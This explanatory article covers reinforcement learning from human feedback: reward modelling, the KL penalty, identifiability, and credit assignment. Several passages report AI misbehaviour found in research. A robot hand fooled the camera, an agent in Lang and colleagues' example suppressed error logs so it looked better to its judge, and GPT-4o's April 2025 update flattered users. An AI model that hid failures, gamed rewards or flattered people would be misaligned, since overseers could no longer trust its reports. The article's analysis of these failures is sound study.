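# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a general framework: reward learning, reference policies and multi-agent extensions

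## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system to do things that people can judge but cannot easily define. People compare samples of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A neural network learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions are used as the reward for training the system. The method first drew wide attention in work on simulated robots and video games, and later became a standard part of making chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems whose developers used it.

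### Policies, episodes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a situation. An episode (or trajectory) is one complete run of behaviour, such as a game or a full answer to a question. A reward is a number assigned to behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average reward per episode. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode ends when the answer is complete.

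A programmer usually writes the reward function. This is easy for Pong, where the score can serve as the reward, but hard for most things people want done. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that it is not clear what function of a robot's sensor readings would capture cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward that only roughly matches the goal tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the reward but not the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

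One way round this is to have a program infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. But that requires someone who can perform the task, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot. People can still recognise a good backflip, and RLHF requires only that. It uses their judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer or episode. The reward model approximates the true reward, which measures what people want and can't be observed directly.

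### The three steps

Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to teach a language model to summarise Reddit posts.

The first step is to collect judgements. For the Hopper, a person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. For the summaries, a labeller read a post and chose the better of two summaries, which could come from the current model, an earlier one or the person who wrote the post. Both teams used comparisons instead of scores out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

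The second step fits the reward model, and for this it needs an assumption about how preferences arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two options, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is 0, people should choose each option half the time. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, so they should choose the better option about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' Elo points to predict who wins. For the robot, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip, and for a summary it is one score for the whole text.

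Training then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded judgements most probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the model scores one summary 1 point higher than another. If the labeller agrees, the loss on that pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeller disagrees, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the developers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. To allow for labeller error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any response was random, so the predicted chance of agreement is only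 95% even when the reward gap is very large.

The third step trains the policy. For the Hopper, this was ordinary reinforcement learning with the predicted reward in place of a programmed one. The policy started from random weights, and new comparisons kept arriving as it improved, so all three steps ran at the same time.

A language model starts from somewhere better. It has already learned from a great deal of text, and usually from human-written examples of the task as well, and developers do not want to lose that. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and penalise departure from it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still give this as the standard objective:

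$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score the reward model gives to the policy $\pi$'s answers across many prompts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers is from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The regularisation strength $\beta$ determines how heavily the divergence counts against the reward. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, its score falls by $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

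According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Without the second constraint, training can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

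### The 2017 experiments

Parts of this method are older than 2017. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the ideas to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Within machine learning, Kaufmann and colleagues point to TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from a human trainer's reward signals, and to two groups that independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2017. Their closest predecessors had used hand-coded features and worked with four degrees of freedom or small discrete problems, whereas the 2017 system used deep networks for both the policy and the reward. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" dates from around 2021.

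They tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a programmed reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to score the results. People made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. In each setting, they also ran a version in which a program answered the queries perfectly using the hidden reward, and a baseline that trained directly on that reward.

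With 700 comparisons, the policy came close to the baseline on every robotics task, though training was less stable. With 1,400 programmed answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the real one, perhaps because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Atari was harder. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the policy trained on programmed answers never reached the baseline. In Qbert, the policy that learned from people failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback beat the baseline, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gives points only for passing it.

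A second set of experiments covered behaviours for which no reward existed. One robot learned the backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and another learned to run on one leg from 800. Across the project, people judged less than 1% of what the policies did. For an Atari run with 5,000 labels, the researchers estimated that the labelling cost about $36 at minimum wage and the computing about $25.

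The evidence from real people is weaker than the headline result suggests. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the other curves average three or five. The researchers themselves supplied the judgements for two of the robotics tasks and all of the new behaviours. Most of the evidence that the algorithm works comes from runs with programmed answers. The claim that people can replace those answers is based on a handful of runs that mostly agree.

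In one check, which is relevant to nearly all later work, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the task, because the policy went on to reach situations that the early comparisons did not cover. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally over and over.

### From robots to language models

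*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added the KL penalty, which came from earlier work on dialogue and music. 5,000 judgements were enough to train the model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 88% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 judgements the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers closely, until they agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons (the researchers agreed with one another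 on 73%). They used 64,832 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method from single tasks to prompts of every kind. For about 33,000 prompts, some 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The resulting models, InstructGPT, were the direct forerunners of today's chatbots. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

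Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the models to the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions, not to human values at large. A separate group of labellers who had produced no training data liked the models about as much. This is some evidence that the models' appeal extends beyond the labellers who trained them, but the same vendors had recruited both groups.

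### Why the framework is general

Very little in the three steps depends on robots or text. The policy-training step accepts a score from any source, and the reward-fitting step needs only a model of how a judgement depends on the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far that second point stretches. They treat a piece of human behaviour as a choice, which takes two ingredients to specify: the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person had, and a grounding function $\psi$ that translates each option into something the robot could do. People choose better options more often, but not always:

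$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. (Their own symbol for it is $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the regularisation strength.) With two episodes on offer and $\kappa=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Other kinds of behaviour differ in the options and the grounding:

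| What the person does | Options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two episodes | The two on show | The episodes themselves |
| Demonstrates the task | Every episode the person could have performed | The episodes themselves |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or leave it alone | Stay still for the rest of the episode, or carry on as planned |
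| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

Surprisingly, switching a robot off conveys more than "stop". The person could have left the robot alone, so the act compares two episodes and shows that they preferred the one in which the robot freezes on the spot. A robot that learns from this can lower the value it assigns to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues also apply the idea to the state of a room. If a carpet between the robot and its goal is pristine, people have presumably been walking round it, so the robot should too.

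Each kind of evidence is expressed as a probability given the reward, so a learner can combine them by multiplying these probabilities, as long as the observations are independent once the reward is fixed. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request at first, and comparisons became better later, for fine adjustments.

This approach is weak when the program doesn't know which options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are the two clips shown. For a demonstration or a push on the robot, the program has to assume what else the person might have done, and a wrong assumption yields a wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues concede that a bad model of the person could leave the robot with a worse reward than one a designer would have written by hand. Casper and colleagues make the same criticism of methods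 that combine several kinds of evidence. Most work on language models has kept to explicit comparisons, where this problem is smallest.

### Where the problems lie

Casper and colleagues sort the known difficulties by whether they come from the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, and add two that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They also mark each problem as tractable or fundamental. Better methodology could reasonably address a tractable problem within RLHF, but overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers must therefore avoid fundamental problems by other means or compensate with other safeguards.

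Casper and colleagues class most problems with human feedback as tractable. For example, people get tired or careless, a malicious labeller can poison the data, and sometimes the labeller cannot see enough. One robot hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of grasping it, because the two looked alike on a flat screen. More camera angles would presumably have helped. But Casper and colleagues consider people's inability to judge difficult work well a fundamental problem, and cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, since training on approval favours whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer.

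The reward model is the weakest component. Four of its five problems are fundamental: a single person's values may not fit any reward function, one function cannot represent many people who disagree, a model can fit every judgement correctly and still generalise badly, and strong optimisation exploits any remaining errors. The fifth problem, the cost of testing reward models, is tractable.

The paper classes most of the policy's problems as tractable: unstable training, vulnerability to adversarial prompts, biases inherited from the starting model and loss of variety in the answers. It classes two as fundamental. A policy can learn the wrong goal from perfectly correct rewards if that goal happened to coincide with the right one during training, and capable policies have an incentive to gain power over their surroundings. Both problems of joint training count as tractable. They are that each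 network shifts the data on which the other depends, which was the weakness seen in Pong, and how often to collect fresh judgements.

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and the classification of some problems can be disputed. For example, an AI assistant might point out the errors in a summary before a person judges it. If human feedback is defined broadly enough to include that person's judgment, the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks seems more like a problem that better methods could solve.

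### Human judgement beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Since 2022, two other sources of reward have come into use alongside human comparisons, and Liu, Shi and Sun treat both as extensions of RLHF. With AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by matching it against the known solution of a mathematics problem, so training needs neither labellers nor a learned reward model. This only works when a program can check the answer, so training for tone, judgement and helpfulness still relies on preferences.

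Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook that describes practice in 2026, that the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is not publicly known. Cost is a reason to use AI comparisons, since a small contract for human ones runs to about half a million dollars over six weeks. The comparisons also work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so they become less useful as the model changes. Many newcomers skip human data altogether. Outsiders can check little of this, because no open model has yet been released with both its human preference data and the method of collecting it. According to Lambert, the other main uses of human labour today are writing training prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what the models can do.

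## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

Even if a developer could collect unlimited comparisons, and so knew exactly how often people prefer each answer to every other answer for every prompt, many different rewards would fit those frequencies. Some of the differences between these rewards don't affect the trained policy, but others can make it worse, particularly when the reward model is based on a wrong assumption about how people judge.

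### Constants and scale

The constant that can be added to every score without changing the loss may differ from prompt to prompt. If $c(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt $x$ alone, then

$$\big[r(x,A)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,B)+c(x)\big]=r(x,A)-r(x,B).$$

A reward model could therefore score every answer to one prompt 100 points higher without changing any prediction. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, notes that, as a result, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code.

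This ambiguity is harmless in the standard training objective. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so $c(x)$ adds the same amount to expected reward whatever the policy does. The ambiguity would matter to a developer who used the scores to find the prompts a model handles worst.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. Let $\kappa$ stand for the judge's reliability, as before, so that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is $\sigma\big(\kappa\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$. The choices determine only the product of $\kappa$ and the reward gap $r(A)-r(B)$. If people choose $A$ 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with $\kappa=1$, or 10 with a much noisier judge, $\kappa=0.1$. Standard reward modelling fixes the scale by assuming $\kappa=1$.

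If $\kappa$ is the same for every comparison, this assumption matters little, because multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the regularisation strength $\beta$ by 10, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway. But if people judge some comparisons more reliably than others, the learned reward overstates some differences and understates others, and no choice of $\beta$ corrects that.

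### Which ambiguities affect the policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best policy, the data are good enough for training that policy, even if they don't show which reward is the true one.

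They apply this to an idealised judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known $\kappa$ and compares whole episodes. Even unlimited comparisons then leave two things undetermined, the reward in situations that no episode can reach and potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. Potential shaping assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each state's number is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's number affects the episode's total. If all starting states have the same number, every episode's total shifts by the same amount, so comparing episodes cannot reveal the change, and the best policy stays the same. If people can also compare fragments of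 episodes, down to single steps, this ambiguity disappears too.

A judge who never makes mistakes provides less information about the reward than one who sometimes does. A perfect judge always picks the better episode, however small the difference, so the choices show only the order of the rewards. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 5 or a short cut that fails half the time and is then worth 0. A perfect judge ranks the successful short cut first, the safe route second and the failed short cut last. This ranking is the same whether success is worth 6 or 60, but the robot should avoid the short cut in the first case, where it is worth 3 on average, and take it in the second, where it is worth 30. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons aren't enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results. A noisy judge provides more information because the frequency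 of mistakes indicates the size of the gap between rewards, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and people judge each pair many times.

The reward for unreachable situations becomes a problem when the environment changes. A robot trained in simulation may later reach states that the simulation ruled out, and its reward there depends on how the reward network happens to generalise. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards learned from demonstrations: if the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the demonstrations do not constrain the average reward of any action whose possible results differ in the new environment.

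### When the better option loses the vote

All this assumes that the judge sees what each option is worth. Casper and colleagues describe a simple case where that fails. Option A is worth 1, and judges always see this. Option B is worth 10, but judges notice its value in only 40% of cases and otherwise conclude that it is worth 0. If they always choose the option that looks better, they pick A 60% of the time.

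A reward model fitted to those choices scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so a policy trained on it will favour A. Yet the judges' own valuations of B average 4, and if the value they overlooked was real, B is worth 10 every time. More comparisons would only confirm that judges choose A 60% of the time, and that share would be the same if B were worth 1,000.

The ranking also depends on how noisy the judges' choices are. If they followed the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the values they perceive, they would pick A 73% of the time when B looks worthless and almost never when they notice B's value. That comes to 44% overall, so the reward model would rank B first. This reverses the earlier ranking, even though the values and what the judges notice are the same.

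Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalise the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as whether the judge noticed something, what day it was, or which criterion the judge was applying. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the others. Fitting a reward to numerical ratings by least squares would instead recover the average value, which in the example above is 1 for A and 4 for B.

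In one example, a dataset from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful and honest answer in some comparisons and the answer that better avoided complying with harmful requests in others. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which criterion people used in each comparison. The judge's identity is often hidden context too, so the same result applies to how RLHF combines the preferences of people who disagree.

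### Wrong models of the judge

Bradley–Terry is one of many models of human choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it assumes errors in people's perception of the rewards follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, and that other curves lead to other training objectives. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference shared by 99.9% of judges implies a reward gap about seven times as large as one shared by 73%. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, it is about five times as large. Both models rank the two options the same way, but they can give different answers about whether a small chance of a very good result is worth a likely small loss.

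Most research on how a wrong model of human behavior affects the inferred reward has used demonstrations. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. But the proof places these differences at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the real person and the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Small divergences did not cause large reward errors in the paper's tests with simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, or with real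 human demonstrations.

Larger mistakes about the person can badly distort the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a biased person was wrongly modelled as the standard noisy judge, and this error hurt the inferred reward far more than the bias itself. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off. A program that assumes foresight will infer that the distant reward can't be worth much more. A wrong assumption about which options the person had can be even worse. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot takes a person's choice for the worst one available, and its estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

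Attention is a more ordinary problem for language models. A labeller can see at a glance that an answer is fluent and confident, but may need half an hour to find the flaw in its reasoning. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this as

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})}=\eta+a\,\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward the judge would find after careful thought, $a$ is the judge's attention to that difference, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. A 50–50 split can mean that the answers are about equally good ($\Delta$ near 0) or that one is much better but hardly anyone noticed ($a$ near 0). The Bradley–Terry model fits a small difference in reward in both cases.

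Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Xing constructs such a case with three answers. In an illustrative version, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The advantages of A are subtle, so it beats B and C 52.5% of the time each. The flaw in C is obvious next to B, so B beats C 62% of the time. On average, A wins 52.5% of its comparisons and B wins about 55%. By the Borda result, the fitted reward ranks B first, although B is worse than A and loses to it in most direct comparisons.

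Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Collecting more choices or changing the type of reward model doesn't help. Even when the attention is known, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as $1/(a^2\Delta^2)$, where $a$ is the attention and $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the answers, so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

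For evidence, Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes contain more cycles than chance would produce, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C does better against A than their scores allow. No single score per model can account for these cycles. They count against the Bradley–Terry model but don't establish that inattention is the cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, attributes cycles to people weighing different qualities in different comparisons. Disagreement among voters could also produce them.

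### Judges who see only part of what happened

In other cases, the judge can't see what matters, however closely they look. This happened with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Casper and colleagues point out that in such cases, what people are shown doesn't determine how good the behaviour is. A reward model that predicted the judges' verdicts perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for moving in front of the object.

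Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. In their model, the judge sees an observation $o(s)$ of each episode $s$ and forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about which episodes $s'$ could have produced it. The judge then compares episodes by their expected reward under that belief. Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of an episode. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns

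$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

up to a constant. This is how good the episode looks, and training maximises it.

The judge overestimates some episodes and underestimates others. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with one that is truly the best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and looks better than the best policy. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but earns less true reward. Their main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. If the truly best policy doesn't look best to the judge, any policy that does must show at least one of the two failures. A policy can meet these definitions without intending to deceive, because they concern its effect on the judge's estimates. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because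 it fits the policy to the same judgements.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software while the judge reads only a log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages, and a hidden failure brings the total to −5. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the judge considers these two explanations equally likely. The judge then values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

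| What the agent does next | True average reward | How it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, because a log that reports no errors looks better to the judge than one that admits a failure. It would select the honest agent only if the judge thought there was more than a 5 in 6 chance that a failure had occurred when the log reported no errors.

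Making the judge more suspicious does not solve the problem. If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. The same judge values attempting the installation and logging the likely failure at −2.5, which is also its true value, so RLHF selects that. In this failure, called overjustification, the agent takes a bad gamble to show that it has nothing to hide. In simulations with an artificial judge, the agent in the first example switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

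### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product involved users' ratings instead of comparisons. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

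OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who rate an answer based on how it feels at that moment don't yet know how following its advice will turn out.

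The tests before release had similar gaps. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but OpenAI measures such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of the tests it uses to decide on a release tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if human approval is used both to train a system and to evaluate it, the training and the evaluation will tend to fail in the same places.

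OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy that data caused.

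### Richer feedback, models of the judge and uncertainty

Numerical ratings would solve the A/B example, since they record how much better an option is. But people give ratings less consistently than comparisons, and Casper and colleagues add that ratings take more effort and depend on the order in which examples appear. *ResponseRank* estimates the strength of preferences as well as their direction, which should produce a better reward from limited data. It still can't determine the constant, or compare kinds of answer that people never compared.

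Response times may also help, as people tend to take longer over close decisions. In a second dataset, of simple perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried information that single choices did not about the size of the gap between options. Gaze acted like a default, pulling choices towards one option. Judges' sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. These comparisons used images, however, and when people judge long answers, a slow response might only mean that the text was long.

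Another option is to combine different kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so collecting data in several environments may help more.

A second approach is to model the judge explicitly. Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs of a simulated judge in four versions of their software examples. It found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. The learner failed in the case shown in the table above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two outcomes from the judge's choices. It can therefore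 overvalue success with errors suppressed and still match every choice, which gives the agent a reason to keep hiding errors. When no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward. Learning a real person's beliefs is harder, because people don't have a probability for every possible course of events.

Xing's 2026 results suggest that a learner is unlikely to be able to infer what the judge pays attention to from ordinary comparisons. They point instead to changing the conditions of judging so that people notice more of what matters. Lang and colleagues propose combining many cheap judgements with a few from people who have seen everything, or letting judges question the model about what happened. Questioning would help only if developers could extract what the model has registered, which is still an unsolved problem.

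The remaining approach is to track uncertainty about the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On the Anthropic data, the range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, exploit that conflict. When the researchers penalized answers with a wide range, the reward model preferred jailbroken answers much less often. But this approach works only if the uncertainty shows up in the data. If nearly all judges overlook the same flaw, their choices look like those of people who see no difference between the answers, and Xing shows that a prior over rewards can't distinguish the two cases either.

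## Assigning credit when feedback comes once per episode

A labeller who prefers one 300-word answer to another gives a single judgement on several hundred tokens, without indicating which sentence made the difference. If an agent takes forty steps on a website and books the wrong flight, thirty-nine of the steps may have been fine. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment. It is hard because the feedback is sparse in time, with one judgement per episode, however many episodes are judged.

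### Two rewards with the same total

In a three-step episode, an agent might have to get every step right. One reward function could give 0, 0 and 6 for the three correct steps, and another 2, 2 and 2. Both add up to 6, so a judgement on the whole episode cannot distinguish them.

The two are related by potential shaping, which adds the change in a state's potential to each reward. With potentials of 0 at the start, 2 after one correct step, 4 after two and 0 everywhere else, (0, 0, 6) becomes

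$$0+(2-0)=2,\qquad 0+(4-2)=2,\qquad 6+(0-4)=2.$$

If the agent gets the third step wrong, the first reward function assigns (0, 0, 0) to the three steps and the second assigns (2, 2, −4). The totals match again, so both functions have the same best policy.

The second function is much easier to learn from. Suppose each step offers ten actions and only one is right. An agent acting at random earns the reward of 6 in one episode out of 1,000, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Under the second function, it earns its first reward of 2 in one episode out of ten, and if it makes a mistake at the third step, it loses 4 points at that step.

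Standard RLHF for language models resembles (0, 0, 6), because the reward model's score arrives at the last token. Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and scores each relative to the others. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that every token in an attempt then gets the same credit. After the failed booking, all forty steps become less likely. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so the errors average out, but only over many attempts. Length can also distort credit. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that when the training loss averages over all tokens, a long action has more influence than a short one with the same credit.

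### Spreading the final score over the tokens

The remedy that needs the least extra computation uses the reward model that the developers already have. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights, which measure how heavily the network draws on each token when it computes the score. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 and gives each token that share of the final score. If an answer scores 6 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the token rewards are 3, 1.8 and 1.2.

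The tokens' shares add up to each answer's original score, so the best policy doesn't change. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training on three tasks. But attention shows which tokens the network used, not whether they made the answer better or worse. Every share has the same sign as the total, so a false claim in an otherwise good answer gets a positive reward, and a large one if the network attended to it closely.

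*RED* (2024) instead scores the answer with the reward model after each token and uses the change in score as that token's reward. Partial scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 give rewards of 2, 2 and 2, and a token that lowers the score gets a negative reward. The partial scores may mean little, however, because the reward model was trained on comparisons of complete answers. If the score stays at 0 until the last token, the rewards are (0, 0, 6) again. Both methods also carry any error in the final score into the token rewards, since they add no new information about what people want.

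### Learning token-level values

A value function is a network that takes an unfinished answer and predicts the final score the policy will reach. It learns from the policy's own answers and their scores. Training then credits each token according to how much better the answer went after it than the network had predicted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, works this way.

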